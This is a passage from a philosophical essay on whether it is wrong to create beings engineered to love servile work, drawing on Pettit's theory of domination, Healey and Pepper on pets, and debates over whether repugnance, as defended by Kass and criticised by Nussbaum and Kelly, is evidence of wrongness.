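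But if there is nobody to persuade, it is hard to see whose reason the makers are disregarding. Parents also shape a baby's first language and much of its taste in food long before it can argue. They have less control over the result than makers do, but Danaher doubts that this is to the parents' credit, since leaving a child's character to chance could just as easily seem reckless. The stronger part of Musiał's reply is that children can later object, but a laundry-lover who grew up in a family could do that too.

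Musiał also applies the charge of manipulation to makers who give someone a passion for the piano, and to a company that builds workers for profit, even if the workers can change employers, stop working altogether and have a life outside work. He thinks makers can avoid the charge only by giving a person no inborn desires, or by letting a lottery they can't predict choose desires that the person can later change. He accepts that even keeping the desire to cause suffering out of the lottery would be manipulative, because he thinks manipulativeness is always objectionable but sometimes justified. But if it is manipulative to make sure that someone isn't a sadist, knowing that an act is manipulative doesn't help us much in deciding whether to do it.

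Danaher draws a more plausible line. He sees no problem with designing a person to be more intelligent and imaginative, so that she can decide for herself what a good life is, but he is uneasy about designing someone for a specific end, such as ironing. That unease extends to the laundry-lover, though Danaher worries mostly about how she would feel when she found out she had been designed for laundry, and she might not mind.

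An act can also show a vice without being wrong. A man who gives to famine relief only to impress his neighbours has a fault, but he should still send the money. Chomanski answers that nobody can make a servant without showing the vice. If so, kind masters make no difference, because the makers have done all the steering before any master meets her. Kind makers would not help either, since they would also be steering her, and a maker without the vice would not build her.

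### The kindly master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit thinks someone can be unfree even if nobody ever interferes with her. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, he traces the idea to the Romans, who gave the example of a slave with a kind and gentle master. The slave is unfree simply because he has a master. In another interview, Prospect's *Just freedom*, Pettit says you can't be free under someone else's will, however nice that person is to you.

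Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives a more exact account. One agent dominates another in a choice if he can interfere in it more or less at will, whether or not he does. Interfering includes removing an option, penalizing it, deceiving the person about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An employer who could fire his staff for their political opinions dominates them even if he lets them say what they like at election time, because they speak freely only with his permission. Domination is clearly objectionable when it extends to what Pettit calls the basic liberties, such as choosing where to live, whom to associate with and how to manage one's own affairs. People have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without anyone's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference.

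On Pettit's account, the servant's contentment doesn't affect whether she is dominated. A person can be in somebody's power and discover it only years later. He contrasts domination with what the philosopher Niko Kolodny calls subordination, which exists only if the people involved register the difference in power. Either the stronger person uses the power or welcomes having it, or the weaker one submits to it, perhaps by feeling grateful that it isn't used. If a family owns the laundry-lover but finds this embarrassing and never gives her an order, and she never thinks about being owned, they dominate her without subordinating her. If she starts to feel grateful that they don't sell her, they subordinate her too.

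Whether this wrong would vanish under kind, incorruptible masters depends on what "incorruptible" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination*, Pettit has said that domination continues until something outside the master's will checks his power, or something inside him disables it, as a deep-seated neurosis might. On this view, masters who could be cruel but always choose not to be still dominate, while masters who are incapable of cruelty don't.

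Critics reply that this makes domination far too common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Friedman's example of a devoted carer who would never hurt a patient but could infect a wound instead of cleaning it, or throw the patient down the stairs. Pettit accepts that, in a state of nature, even loving mothers dominate their children. Friedman would rather say that only actual or attempted interference counts as domination. The encyclopedia suggests a better answer, that domination depends on what people can do without risking punishment. A carer who would go to prison for pushing a patient down the stairs has less power over that patient than one who would get away with it.

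That answer also suggests what to do about the laundry-lover. The family has no more power over her than an ordinary employer would if nobody owns her, she is free to leave, and the courts protect her as they protect everyone else. She can be just as contented as before. Pettit's argument is therefore a strong objection to owning contented servants but a weak one to making them.

However, her makers might keep a device that could rewrite her desires, a power that ordinary employers lack. They could then change what she chose without removing any of her options, which seems at least as bad as the kinds of interference Pettit lists. They would dominate her even if they never used the device. Danaher points out that the same technology could let a designed person reject her purpose by having herself reprogrammed. So the device could make her either much less free than other people or somewhat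 freer, depending on who holds it.

### Power that needs a justification

Pets are the closest real case to contented servants of kind masters. Healey and Pepper (2025), in *Pets, Power and Legitimacy*, argue that even kind owners hold unjustifiable power over their pets. They start from the liberal idea that no individual naturally has authority over another, so anyone who has it must justify it. The usual justification is consent, but pets rarely choose their households and have no real way to leave.

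Healey and Pepper think power over someone has to be justified by that person's interests. You can't justify having power over your neighbour because he would chop your firewood, even if you would gain more than he would lose. They apply the same rule to young children and people with dementia, who may need others to decide for them but still aren't there for others to use. On this view, a family with power over the laundry-lover can enjoy the clean shirts but can't use them to justify the power.

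The family might say that its power is good for her, because she would be miserable if nobody managed the supply of laundry. Healey and Pepper answer a similar claim about pets with the story of Anna, who pushes a child into a pond because she craves the feeling of giving orders. Three bystanders can save the child, but only by following Anna's instructions, because she alone knows the area. They have to obey her, but they can complain that her power over them is illegitimate, since she caused the emergency that requires it. Likewise, owners can't justify the institution of pet keeping by pointing out that pets need looking after, because people bred them to need it. People today didn't start domestication, but Healey and Pepper hold them responsible for continuing it, much as early nineteenth-century British and American men were responsible for upholding a power over women that they hadn't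 invented.

The makers of the laundry-lover are easier to defend than Anna, because she endangers a child, whereas a craving that someone always satisfies may not be a misfortune. But the makers resemble Anna if they gave the servant the craving so that the servant would need them.

Parents also create dependants on purpose. Healey and Pepper reply that we usually assume people may have children, but we can't assume they may breed pets. They add that a good upbringing aims to end the child's dependence, whereas a pet stays under its owner's control for life. This second point matters for a servant with an adult's intelligence, who doesn't need a guardian even on her first day and would do the laundry without one. The family therefore has no good reason to hold more power over her than an employer has, and we should question its motives if it insists on more.

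A master's kindness doesn't answer these complaints, which are about why he has power rather than how he uses it. It would partly answer another of Healey and Pepper's complaints, that power exposes pets to a risk of harm. A powerful person may harm a dependant because he doesn't care about her interests, wants to use her, or misunderstands what she needs. Kindness removes the first two dangers, but even a kind and incorruptible master can be wrong about what is good for her.

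### When the master turns cruel

The house-elves in J. K. Rowling's Harry Potter novels live with much worse risks. Most of them enjoy serving a wizard family, but magic also forces them to follow its direct orders, and they are free only if their master gives them clothes. In an online discussion of whether creating them was evil, one reader argued that their liking for chores is harmless, and that the evil is that they can suffer and can't do anything about it. They can't defend themselves, demand better treatment or leave, and a cruel master can get them to blame and injure themselves. The best they can hope for is that someone kinder will inherit them, or that they will accidentally annoy their master enough to be dismissed, which hurts them too. The reader compared making one to giving a punching bag the ability to feel pain and to dread its future.

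This explains much of what is disturbing about house-elves without condemning contented service. Another reader replied that a being who merely valued serving very highly would move to a different master once the first had caused it enough pain. As long as it was allowed to leave, its makers would not have created a being that would put up with any amount of abuse.

Permission to go may not be enough, though. Healey and Pepper borrow four conditions from the political theorist Robert Goodin, who thinks dependence is especially dangerous when all of them hold:

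- One side has much more power than the other.
- The weaker side needs what the relationship provides in order to protect its vital interests.
- It can't get this anywhere else.
- The stronger side can give or withhold it at will.

A house-elf meets all four conditions. A laundry-lover who could find dirty clothes in any house on the street fails the third, so no single family has much power over her. Walker's robot nanny always meets it, because nobody else can offer her the children she was made to look after. A right to leave is therefore worth much less to her than to the laundry-lover. Makers who choose between giving a servant a love of laundry and a love of one family are also choosing how easily a cruel employer could trap her.

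A real guarantee of exit would therefore have to include somewhere else to go and a disposition to go there when things get bad. Makers would find it hard to check the disposition before selling the servant, since the obvious test is to treat her cruelly and see whether she leaves. If the guarantee worked, the objection would apply only to the harm a cruel master could do before she left, a risk that human employees also run. If her masters were also kind and never made serious mistakes, the objection would no longer apply, provided that their heirs were just as kind.

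### Getting used to servants

Contented servants could also be bad for other people. Kant worried that a man who shoots his dog becomes harder towards people, and Petersen quotes David Levy making a modern version of this argument about robots. Levy doesn't think robots are sentient, but he thinks treating them badly would send the message that we may treat humans the same way. Petersen replies that this doesn't apply to servants who are persons. He says we should treat them well because they are persons, and that letting people do what they want isn't usually cruel.

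Petersen then considers a version that does apply, in which someone whose laundry is always done by an enthusiast might start to expect the same cheerful service from people who hate doing it. He answers that when some people like haggis, we don't conclude that everyone does. He adds, following Mill, that any moral standard works badly if everyone is an idiot. He would introduce such servants cautiously and with a strong education programme, and he thinks children who met them might learn to respect a wider range of ends than they could find among humans.

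The haggis example is too easy, because nobody gains by believing that a stranger likes haggis. An employer does gain by believing that his cleaner enjoys her work, and people already believe such things. George Orwell, who had washed dishes in a Paris restaurant, told his readers never to be sorry for a waiter, because he thought waiters rather liked the servile side of the job. He may have been right about the waiters he knew. But an employer who wanted to believe the same of his cleaner would find it easier if thousands of engineered servants really did enjoy serving, especially if they looked like everyone else.

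Chomanski also worries that the makers might get used to arranging one kind of person's choices and then start arranging other people's. These factual predictions could turn out to be false. In a world where power corrupts nobody, they would be false by definition and this explanation would fail.

### A precedent for altering others

Another reader in the house-elf discussion worried about what people would be agreeing to if they accepted house-elves. In the reader's scenario, humans who keep elves meet aliens to whom humans and elves look nearly identical. The aliens say that they would feel queasy about making servants out of their own kind, and that elves are too small to be useful on their ships. Since humans evidently see nothing wrong with such creatures, the aliens ask them to explain how to modify a full-sized human brain, and perhaps to supply a few volunteers. Some humans are horrified,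 but others have always said that the elves were fine and don't want to admit that their opponents had a point, so the aliens can wait until a friendlier faction is in power.

A defender of contented servants could refuse to supply the volunteers, because changing an existing person's desires is different from designing someone from scratch. Refusing would be harder if the aliens offered to grow new humans who loved working on spaceships. But if making the elves was innocent, growing these humans may be too, in which case the precedent leads to nothing bad. The argument therefore can't show that making the first servants was wrong in itself.

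The argument is more persuasive when it is about rules. The reader suggests that it may be safer to keep morality simple enough for a twelve-year-old to understand. A rule against designing any person for use is easy to state and enforce. If Petersen is right, a more accurate rule would permit it when the servant is designed from scratch, can reflect and has somewhere else to go, but people who want servants will find that rule easier to bend. Someone else in the discussion asked what we should do if the moral truth is too complicated for twelve-year-olds. One answer is that a law can forbid more than morality does, as speed limits do.

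This danger would remain even if masters treated their own servants kindly, because it comes from whoever uses the precedent next. It would end only if everyone who might ever make servants were also incorruptible.

### Servants in a democracy

One political objection to creating willing servants, made in 2026 about AI systems with moral status, concerns the relationship that makers set up with them. On this view, a relationship is democratic if those under power can contest the rules and help to change them, however happy or unhappy they are. It is authoritarian if the powerful shape what the others want and then cite their consent as proof that the arrangement is legitimate. The main comparison is with North Korea, where songs, portraits, lessons and public rituals teach young children that happiness means serving the leader. Many of them may grow up proud to serve but keep some private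 doubts, which makers could remove from a servant altogether. A country that made such servants could be democratic among its human citizens and authoritarian towards everyone else, as earlier democracies were towards slaves and women. The fear is that its people would come to treat self-government as a privilege of their own group.

The comparison with North Korea shows clearly why the servants' consent proves so little. It is weaker evidence that making them is wrong, because North Korea shapes the minds of children who already exist and punishes those who dissent, while the makers of the laundry-lover don't have to do either.

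Shulman's worry about manufactured votes is more practical. Suppose a town has 10,000 human voters, and a company builds 12,000 servants who will always vote as it wishes. If the town lets them vote, the company controls every election. If it doesn't, more than half of its adults have no say in how they are governed. Even if the owners were kind and incorruptible and nobody's democratic habits decayed, the voters would still be living under a benevolent despot. The company could avoid the problem by engineering only the servants' desire to do laundry and leaving their politics alone. That desire doesn't commit anyone to a view on local taxes, and 12,000 servants who disagreed about taxes would threaten democracy no more than 12,000 people who shared any other occupation.

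## Whether repugnance is evidence of wrongness

Most of the objections so far apply only to some contented servants. If a servant who was made to love doing laundry also has friends, knows her own worth, votes as she likes and could easily find another family to work for, almost none of them apply to her. Many people would still recoil from making her. They might say that this feeling is itself a reason to think it wrong, even if nobody can explain why it is. They can treat the feeling as evidence without thinking that it makes the act wrong, just as a headache can be evidence of a gas leak without causing the leak.

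### Kass and the wisdom of repugnance

The best-known defence of the idea that repugnance is evidence of wrongness is Leon Kass's *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), which argued against human cloning soon after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. Kass, a bioethicist, noticed that people called the prospect grotesque or revolting but often couldn't say why. He conceded that revulsion isn't an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them. But in crucial cases, he wrote, repugnance expresses "deep wisdom" that reason can't fully articulate.

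He supports this with examples: incest between a father and a consenting daughter, sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, eating human flesh, rape and murder. He doubts anyone has a fully adequate argument for our horror at these acts, but he denies that this makes the horror suspect. He is more suspicious of people who try to explain the wrongness of incest only by the genetic risks of inbreeding.

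Mutilating a corpse is a better example than rape or murder of an act we can know is wrong without being able to say why. It is easy to say what is wrong with rape and murder, but a corpse has no feelings to hurt, and most of us are more certain that mutilating it is wrong than we are of any explanation. The example shows that people can be right to recoil before they have found the reason. It doesn't show that the reason can't be found, or that people are right every time they recoil.

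In a later essay for The New Republic (2001), Kass wrote that the contented people of *Brave New World* are so diminished that they can't recognise what they have lost. He thinks a free society could end up in the same condition without any World Controllers, by choosing the health, comfort and peace of mind that people want. On this view, the Deltas' contentment doesn't count in favour of their lives, and the reader's repugnance matters because the reader still knows what is missing. But the lack Kass describes is that Huxley's people don't read, write, think, love or govern themselves. The laundry-lover can do all of these, so if her life lacks something, it must be something he doesn't list.

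Kass adds in the same essay that reason can partly articulate our repugnance at cloning, and he gives four objections. Two would also apply to contented servants, namely that cloning turns having children into a kind of manufacture and that it gives parents despotic control over what a child will be. These resemble the objections from manipulation and autonomy, and we can assess them without relying on repugnance. Kass's view is distinctive because it still gives repugnance some weight after we have assessed every argument we can state.

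In *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance* (2016), the philosophers McConnell and Kennett point out that Kass never makes clear what role repugnance plays. It might be how we learn what to value, or it might only signal a threat to something we already value. In the second case, someone who recoils from the laundry-lover should in principle be able to say what is threatened. But if repugnance is how we learn what to value, we have nothing to check it against.

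McConnell and Kennett also note that Kass wants anyone who dismisses a widespread repugnance to bear the burden of argument, but accepts that surgeons are right to overcome their repugnance at cutting into a body. So he needs a way to tell when the feeling should give way. He says that cloning repels us because we sense a violation, not because it is strange. McConnell and Kennett reply that he gives no way to tell these two kinds of repugnance apart, and they doubt that the feelings themselves differ enough to distinguish them. Max Berger likewise could not tell which kind of repugnance he felt at his sausages.

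### Nussbaum and Kelly on disgust

In *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, Nussbaum (2004) argues that emotions contain judgements, which may be sound or unsound like any others. Whether anger is reasonable, for example, depends on who is angry, at whom and about what. She therefore doesn't exclude feelings from moral argument, which would be one way to reject Kass's view.

She thinks disgust is suspect as a type of emotion because of its content. Disgust involves shrinking from contamination, which she connects with a wish not to be an animal or have an animal's body. People who are uncomfortable with their own bodies project that discomfort onto others, and she traces much of the history of misogyny, anti-Semitism and the loathing of gay people to this habit. In an interview with Sanchez in *Soundbite*, she adds the traditional Hindu caste hierarchy. That example is relevant here because higher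 castes have long treated people who clean latrines as polluting. Someone who recoils from Petersen's sewage worker, who loves her job, may be reacting mostly to the sewage.

Nussbaum also shows that disgust is an unreliable guide to wrongness in both directions. She is answering Patrick Devlin, a British judge who thought the law could forbid homosexual acts if ordinary people found them disgusting enough. Many people have felt disgust at interracial marriage, or at seeing disabled people in public, though neither endangered society. But racism and sexism rarely disgusted anyone in societies where they were common, and people can even admire sharp business practice. She allows that if disgust reliably accompanied violations of human dignity, we would have the beginnings of a case for using it in law.

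Nussbaum is mainly concerned with what the law should punish. A feeling could be much too unreliable for that and still be some evidence about right and wrong. She also wants to keep indignation, which responds to wrongful harm and rests on reasons that people can share in public. She would discount disgust at the laundry-lover, but if what we feel is indignation, she would ask what the harm is. People who recoil from a happy servant find that hard to answer.

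The philosopher Daniel Kelly reaches a similar conclusion from the evolutionary history of disgust. In *Yuck!* (2011), he argues that disgust combines two old defences, one against eating poison and the other against catching diseases, and that it later evolved to help enforce social rules and mark off one's own group from others. The original defences err on the side of caution, because refusing good meat does less harm than eating bad meat. Kelly thinks disgust is still overcautious in its social roles. It is triggered too easily and makes whatever triggered it seem tainted, so he thinks we should give it no weight in deciding what is wrong.

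A feeling's origin doesn't settle how well it works now. The small bones in our ears, for example, evolved from the jawbones of our distant ancestors, and we hear well with them. Kelly's point about caution is harder to answer because it gives us a specific reason to expect false alarms.

### The debunking argument

Critics of repugnance often have something like the following argument in mind.

1. People believe that making the laundry-lover is wrong because the idea repels them.
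2. It would repel them just as much whether or not it was wrong.
3. A belief has no support if it rests only on something that would have been the same whether or not the belief was true.
4. So, unless they have some other reason, their belief that making her is wrong has no support.

Premise 1 is probably true of most people who read about her for the first time. It is less clearly true of Bales or Schwitzgebel, who have given arguments. A critic may suspect that they felt repugnance first and then looked for arguments to justify it. They may have, but the quality of an argument doesn't depend on why its author looked for it.

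Premise 2 requires us to imagine that making her is innocent when it is in fact wrong, or the reverse, while everything else about the case stays the same. It is hard to know what this would involve, because two cases that are alike in every other way are presumably both wrong or both innocent. We can avoid this difficulty by looking at many strange arrangements, some wrong and some harmless, and asking whether people recoil from the wrong ones more often.

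Even if all its premises are true, the debunking argument shows only that a person's repugnance is no evidence of wrongness, not that the act is permissible. Similarly, if your uncle dislikes every film he sees, his disliking tonight's film is no reason to think it is either bad or good. Someone who wants to press the laundry button needs a separate argument, such as Petersen's claim that it adds a worthwhile life to the world and harms nobody.

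We often treat acts as permissible until somebody shows that they are wrong. If we start from that presumption, debunking the only objection to an act has the same effect as defending it. The presumption seems reasonable for making a new product, but less obviously so for creating a new kind of person, because we can't undo that if it turns out to be a mistake.

### How much a recoil could show

Premise 2 is probably too strong, since people's repugnance may be somewhat sensitive to wrongness without being very sensitive. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that there are 200 strange new arrangements, of which 100 are wrong and 100 are harmless. Before we know how anyone reacts to an arrangement, there is an even chance that it is wrong. Bayes' rule tells us how far a recoil should change that:

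> P(wrong, given recoil) = P(recoil, given wrong) × P(wrong) ÷ P(recoil)

Two hypothetical groups of observers both recoil from 90 of the wrong arrangements, but the jumpy group also recoils from 80 of the harmless ones and the discerning group from only 20.

| | Jumpy observers | Discerning observers |
|---|---|---|
| Recoil from wrong arrangements | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Recoil from harmless arrangements | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
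| Chance of wrongness if they recoil | 90 ÷ 170, about 53% | 90 ÷ 110, about 82% |
| Chance of wrongness if they stay calm | 10 ÷ 30, about 33% | 10 ÷ 90, about 11% |

When the jumpy group recoils, the chance that an arrangement is wrong rises only from 50% to about 53%. When the discerning group recoils, it rises to about 82%. The groups are equally good at noticing wrongs, so the difference comes entirely from how often they recoil from harmless things. This is a problem for Kass's six examples, which suggest that we recoil from terrible acts, as hardly anyone denies, but don't show how often we also recoil from harmless ones.

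We learn more from people who flinch at nearly everything when they don't flinch at something. The chance that it is wrong then falls to about 33%, which is modest evidence in its favour.

The result also depends on our initial estimate. Someone whom Petersen has nearly persuaded might think there is a 10% chance that making the laundry-lover is wrong. A recoil from the jumpy group should raise that to about 11%, and one from the discerning group to about 33%. Even good evidence can leave such a person thinking it is probably fine to press the button.

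Widespread repugnance is weaker evidence than it would be if people reacted independently. If ten jumpy observers reacted independently and all recoiled, an even chance of wrongness would rise to about 76%. But most of us first met the idea of contented servants in the same few stories, and we learned what to find disgusting from similar parents. If ten people flinch because they have all read about the electrified floor in *Brave New World*, their reactions together provide closer to one person's worth of evidence than ten.

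Repugnance would count in favour of an arrangement only if people recoiled from harmless arrangements more often than from wrong ones. If they recoiled from 60 of 100 harmless arrangements and 30 of 100 wrong ones, their repugnance would lower the chance that an arrangement was wrong from 50% to about 33%. Perhaps some societies that accepted slavery and abhorred interracial marriage came close to this. But nobody has shown that it is true of us in general, and a defender of contented servants would have to show that to turn the debunking argument into an argument for making them.

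We can't easily tell which group we resemble, because both sides choose their examples. Kass chooses acts that nearly everyone still condemns after thinking about them. McConnell and Kennett cite Viscount Helmsley, who told the House of Commons in 1912 that the conduct of militant suffragettes was "little short of nauseating", and they mention that Kass himself finds it unacceptable to lick an ice cream in public. We remember cases like these because people later changed their minds or never agreed. A fair sample would also include the bad ideas that people found revolting, dropped at once and forgot. Nobody has such a sample, but if Kelly is right about the caution built into disgust, we are probably nearer the jumpy group when we face something new.

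### Petersen and Bales on the record

Petersen admits that he sometimes can't shake the sense that there is "something ethically fishy" about making contented servants. He doesn't know whether this is the beginning of a better objection or something like the fear of stepping onto a transparent bridge that one knows is safe. Until someone produces that objection, he gives the feeling little weight, because gut reactions have a poor record. He thinks they are least reliable when people respond to others who differ from them in skin colour, religion or sexual orientation, and he suspects that his own unease may be another case of this.

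Bales replies in a note that people can reach a judgement against willing servitude through careful reflection, not just by gut reaction. He adds that instinctive sympathy has helped drive many moral reforms. He thinks this history is a reason to take proper account of our instincts rather than ignore them.

McConnell and Kennett discuss a fictional example that supports him. Huckleberry Finn believes it is wrong to help Jim, an escaped slave. When he thinks it over, he finds reasons to hand Jim in and none to help him. He helps anyway out of compassion, and he is right to, because the principles he learned from a slaveholding society are wrong. If Huck had dismissed his feeling because he couldn't defend it, he would have done something terrible.

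But Huck knows Jim, and his compassion responds to Jim's fear and his wish to be free. The laundry-lover doesn't wish to be free. If we feel for her as Huck feels for Jim, we will want her to have plenty of laundry. That sympathy helps explain why the World State shouldn't shock babies and why a family shouldn't lock the laundry-room door. It doesn't by itself explain why nobody should have made her. Bales could say that we should feel for her because her makers treated her as a tool, but then our sympathy depends on his argument about respect and isn't separate evidence for it.

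Familiarity also matters because it gives people a chance to learn when their judgements are wrong. According to McConnell and Kennett, research suggests that experts make good quick judgements within their own field, but also need slower reflection to acquire and use their skill. A nurse who senses that a patient is about to get worse has seen many patients, and has found out afterwards when she was wrong. Nobody has this kind of experience with contented servants. We have long experience of human slavery, which is why Bales trusts our judgements about it more. But the people we learned from mostly wanted to be free, so it is unclear how much of what we learned applies to beings who don't.

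Petersen's comparison with bigotry isn't exact either. Bigots have usually used their disgust to deny people things that those people wanted. Someone who objects to making the laundry-lover may have nothing against her and may treat her as an equal once she exists. The comparison is closer when the objection is that such people shouldn't exist, since she could then fairly ask whether the objectors were worried for her or put off by her.

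People who feel no repugnance can be mistaken too. Petersen points out that not very long ago, decent thinkers believed they had good reasons for permitting human slavery. His warning about people who stand to gain from willing servants is a debunking argument against his own side. If people approve of the arrangement because they want their laundry done, they would approve of it even if it were wrong, so their approval is no evidence that it is permissible.

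Suppose, in the same invented example, that people who would profit stay calm about 70 of the 100 wrong arrangements and 80 of the 100 harmless ones. Their calm then lowers the chance of wrongness only from 50% to about 47%. We should therefore pay more attention to whether people with nothing to gain stay calm. People who recoil are not usually doing so to save money.

### Changing one thing at a time

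Another way to test the repugnance is to change one feature of a case and see whether the feeling changes. If it changes when the moral reasons haven't, it is probably a response to something irrelevant. It also fails as a guide if it stays the same when those reasons change. Petersen's Person-o-Matic suits this method because he presents its buttons in a series, each only slightly different from the last. He argues from the series that if the first button is permissible, so are the later ones.

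The claims below about people's reactions are based on what philosophers and readers have reported or guessed, and sometimes on what seems likely. The moral reasons come from earlier sections.

| Change | Does the reaction shift? | Does a moral reason shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Flesh to metal, with the same mind | It probably weakens | No |
| A love of sculpture to a love of cancer research | Hardly | Yes, both ways: more use to others, and more like being made for use |
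| Cancer research to helping everyone | Probably not much | Yes: her aims now depend on what other people want |
| Helping everyone to nursing one family's children | It grows | Yes: she now depends on one family |
| Nursing to laundry | It probably grows again | Yes, both ways: less dependence, but perhaps less worthwhile work |
| A person who loves laundry to a dog that loves fetching | It nearly disappears | Yes: the dog can't reflect on its life |
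| A mind like ours to a strange one that suffers as much | Sympathy fades | No |
| Sighted hens to blind hens in the same crowded barn | It appears | Yes, but probably in favour of the blind hens |

The first button in the series makes an ordinary baby, not a servant. A couple give their DNA to the machine, which combines the DNA as nature might have done and grows the baby in an artificial womb. Petersen expects some people to find even this abhorrent, though the result is a person like any other and the method could help couples who can't otherwise have children. He quotes Douglas Adams's joke that anything invented after you turn thirty-five is against the natural order of things. If this button repels someone, part of what they feel about the laundry button is probably a reaction to the machine. They should discount that part before deciding what the rest shows about servitude.

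#### Flesh and metal

In Petersen's thought experiment, each button that makes a person of flesh has one beside it that makes a robot with the same kind of mind. Petersen can think of only two ways the difference in material could matter. Either the material itself matters, or the appetites that come with it do, so that it is all right to make someone who likes carbohydrates but not someone who likes pure hydrogen. Neither is promising. Yet he expects people's intuitive objections to be strongest when servants are organic and look human, and Weisgerber made a similar guess about readers of science fiction. So repugnance probably varies with a servant's material and appearance without any reason for the difference.

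So at least one of the two reactions is mistaken, but this doesn't show which. Petersen thinks we should be as relaxed about servants made of flesh as about those made of metal. Bales, by contrast, suspects that if scientists were about to engineer a new species of intelligent living creatures, we would see at once that it was morally impoverished to make them mere servants. He hopes we can apply the same outlook to machines.

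People may be calm about the robot because they don't really believe it has a mind, even when the story says it does. If so, they aren't reacting to the case as described, and the flesh version is the better test. But a flesh servant also reminds them of the Deltas and of real slaves, whose suffering is not part of the story, so they may not be reacting to the case as described there either.

#### From sculpture to laundry

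Few people seem to mind much if a machine that makes people to order produces someone who loves to sculpt, and they might mind even less if she loved cancer research. But Petersen points out that if we order a person who longs to cure cancer because we want the cure, we have designed someone to serve us. Anyone who thinks it wrong to choose a person's deepest desires for our own benefit should object to making the researcher as much as to making someone who loves doing laundry. They could say that a cure for cancer is important enough to outweigh the objection, but the objection would still apply.

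The next person is engineered to like nothing better than making other people happy. Petersen thinks a world with such people in it would be a good one to be born into. We admire humans who are a little like her, so our repugnance is probably mild. Bales thinks her autonomy would be impaired too, because it is wrong to create people as "mere hammers in the hands of morality". If he is right, most people feel little repugnance here at a wrong that repels them when the servant does housework.

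A small change to her design makes her want to help only humans, not other artificial people like herself. This gives us a new reason for concern, because she now seems to rank her own kind below ours. Readers can easily pass over the change without feeling anything.

When the machine offers a nanny devoted to one family's children, both the repugnance and the reasons for it become stronger, since a cruel family could trap her more easily than it could trap the laundry-lover. Yet more people would probably recoil from a designed launderer or sewage worker than from a designed nanny. They could say that raising children is more worthwhile than washing shirts, which would be a good reason on some theories of welfare. But repugnance also varies with the job's social standing, and people have long looked down on ordinary laundresses.

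#### Retrievers and stranger minds

Almost nobody recoils from a Labrador fetching a stick, though breeders gave it the desire to fetch. Petersen counts satisfying that desire as part of the dog's own good. In this case, the difference in our reaction does match a difference in the reasons, since a dog can't ask whether there is more to life than fetching. Bales makes the related point that a Labrador has a simpler kind of agency than a person has, so respecting that agency probably requires much less.

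But the dog is also more familiar than the laundry-lover, and that might explain why we react to them differently. We could separate familiarity from simplicity by imagining an animal that is simple but new. Suppose a company engineered an otter that loved to carry people's shopping. Many people would surely find this creepy, even if the otter were no cleverer than a Labrador and just as happy. If they got used to it within a year or two, that would be some evidence that they had first reacted to its novelty.

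We could also keep the dog's desires but make it more intelligent, as Petersen does with his retriever. He thinks we anthropomorphise if we assume that fetching must leave it unfulfilled. Bales would rather consider humans, whom we know, than extend his judgement to intelligent dogs. That seems wise if we want to know which judgements to trust, though the laundry-lover is also very unlike anyone we know.

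Someone in the online discussion of house-elves remarked that our sympathy fades as minds become less like ours. House-elves weep and take pride in their work, so readers can easily feel for them. Suppose a servant had the same capacity for pain but showed it by slowly changing colour. We would probably feel less for it if someone scalded it, but we would have just as much reason to stop them. So when a servant is very strange, observers' calm is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and feeling too little may be the more serious mistake.

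### Blind chickens

The last case involves animals that might exist in large numbers. In a 2008 paper, the philosopher Paul Thompson discussed hens that are blind from birth and seem to suffer less than sighted hens when crowded together. If farms are going to crowd their hens anyway, concern for the hens' welfare seems to favour the blind ones. Yet most people find it repugnant to breed blind hens to suit crowded barns, and Thompson found it difficult to justify this reaction with the usual arguments in animal ethics. He called this the blind chicken problem.

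Clare Palmer replied in 2011 that the non-identity problem makes the puzzle even deeper than Thompson suggested. If a farmer switches to a blind strain, the chicks that hatch are not the ones that would otherwise have hatched. No hen has lost her sight, so critics can't say that the farmer harmed the hens by blinding them. The farmer also can't claim to have helped any hen, since none suffers less than she otherwise would have. He can say only that there is less suffering in the barn than there would have been with sighted hens.

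The blind hens resemble contented servants in that someone has fitted a creature to its conditions instead of changing the conditions. People who feel repugnance at this may still be responding to something morally relevant, even if no hen has a complaint. A farmer with a barn full of miserable hens could give them more room. Comparing blind hens only with sighted hens in the same barn leaves out that option, and people may recoil because they remember it. If so, they are reacting to the farmer's decision to change the birds instead of the barn. They could fairly feel the same about makers who designed a servant not to mind a freezing laundry room. They would have less reason to feel it if the servant loved laundry and worked in a warm room, because her makers would not be withholding better treatment from her.

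## What experiments show about repugnance and judgements of happiness

Anyone who tries to debunk repugnance assumes that it leads people to condemn an arrangement whether or not the arrangement is wrong. Psychologists have tested a similar claim by inducing a feeling unrelated to the act people are judging and seeing whether they judge it more harshly. Others have studied which emotion accompanies condemnation, and whether moral opinions affect how happy or how conscious we think someone is. The researchers didn't ask anyone about a contented servant, so their results apply to the laundry-lover only by analogy.

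### Disgust from an irrelevant source

In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read accounts of wrongdoing and judged the same act more harshly if the account contained their word. Later experimenters induced disgust with a foul-smelling spray, a filthy desk, or a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which an addict digs through a revolting toilet. Some also found harsher judgements, but others found no difference.

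Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 experiments of this kind, 19 of them unpublished. They measured the effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' average judgements divided by the typical spread of judgements within a group. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The overall effect was 0.11, which means a randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect.

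Even that may be too high. The published experiments averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, probably because experiments that found no effect were less likely to be published. When Landy and Goodwin corrected the published results for this, the effect disappeared. They also point out that sitting at a greasy desk may annoy people as well as disgust them, and the annoyance could explain some of the harshness of their judgements.

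Bad tastes and smells seemed to affect moral judgements more than disgusting pictures did, largely because of one experiment. In 2011, Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz, the sentimentalist philosopher, gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, a sweet berry punch or water. The participants then rated six acts, including a man eating his dead dog and a student taking library books without checking them out. Those who had the bitter drink judged the acts much more harshly than those who had water (*d* = 1.09).

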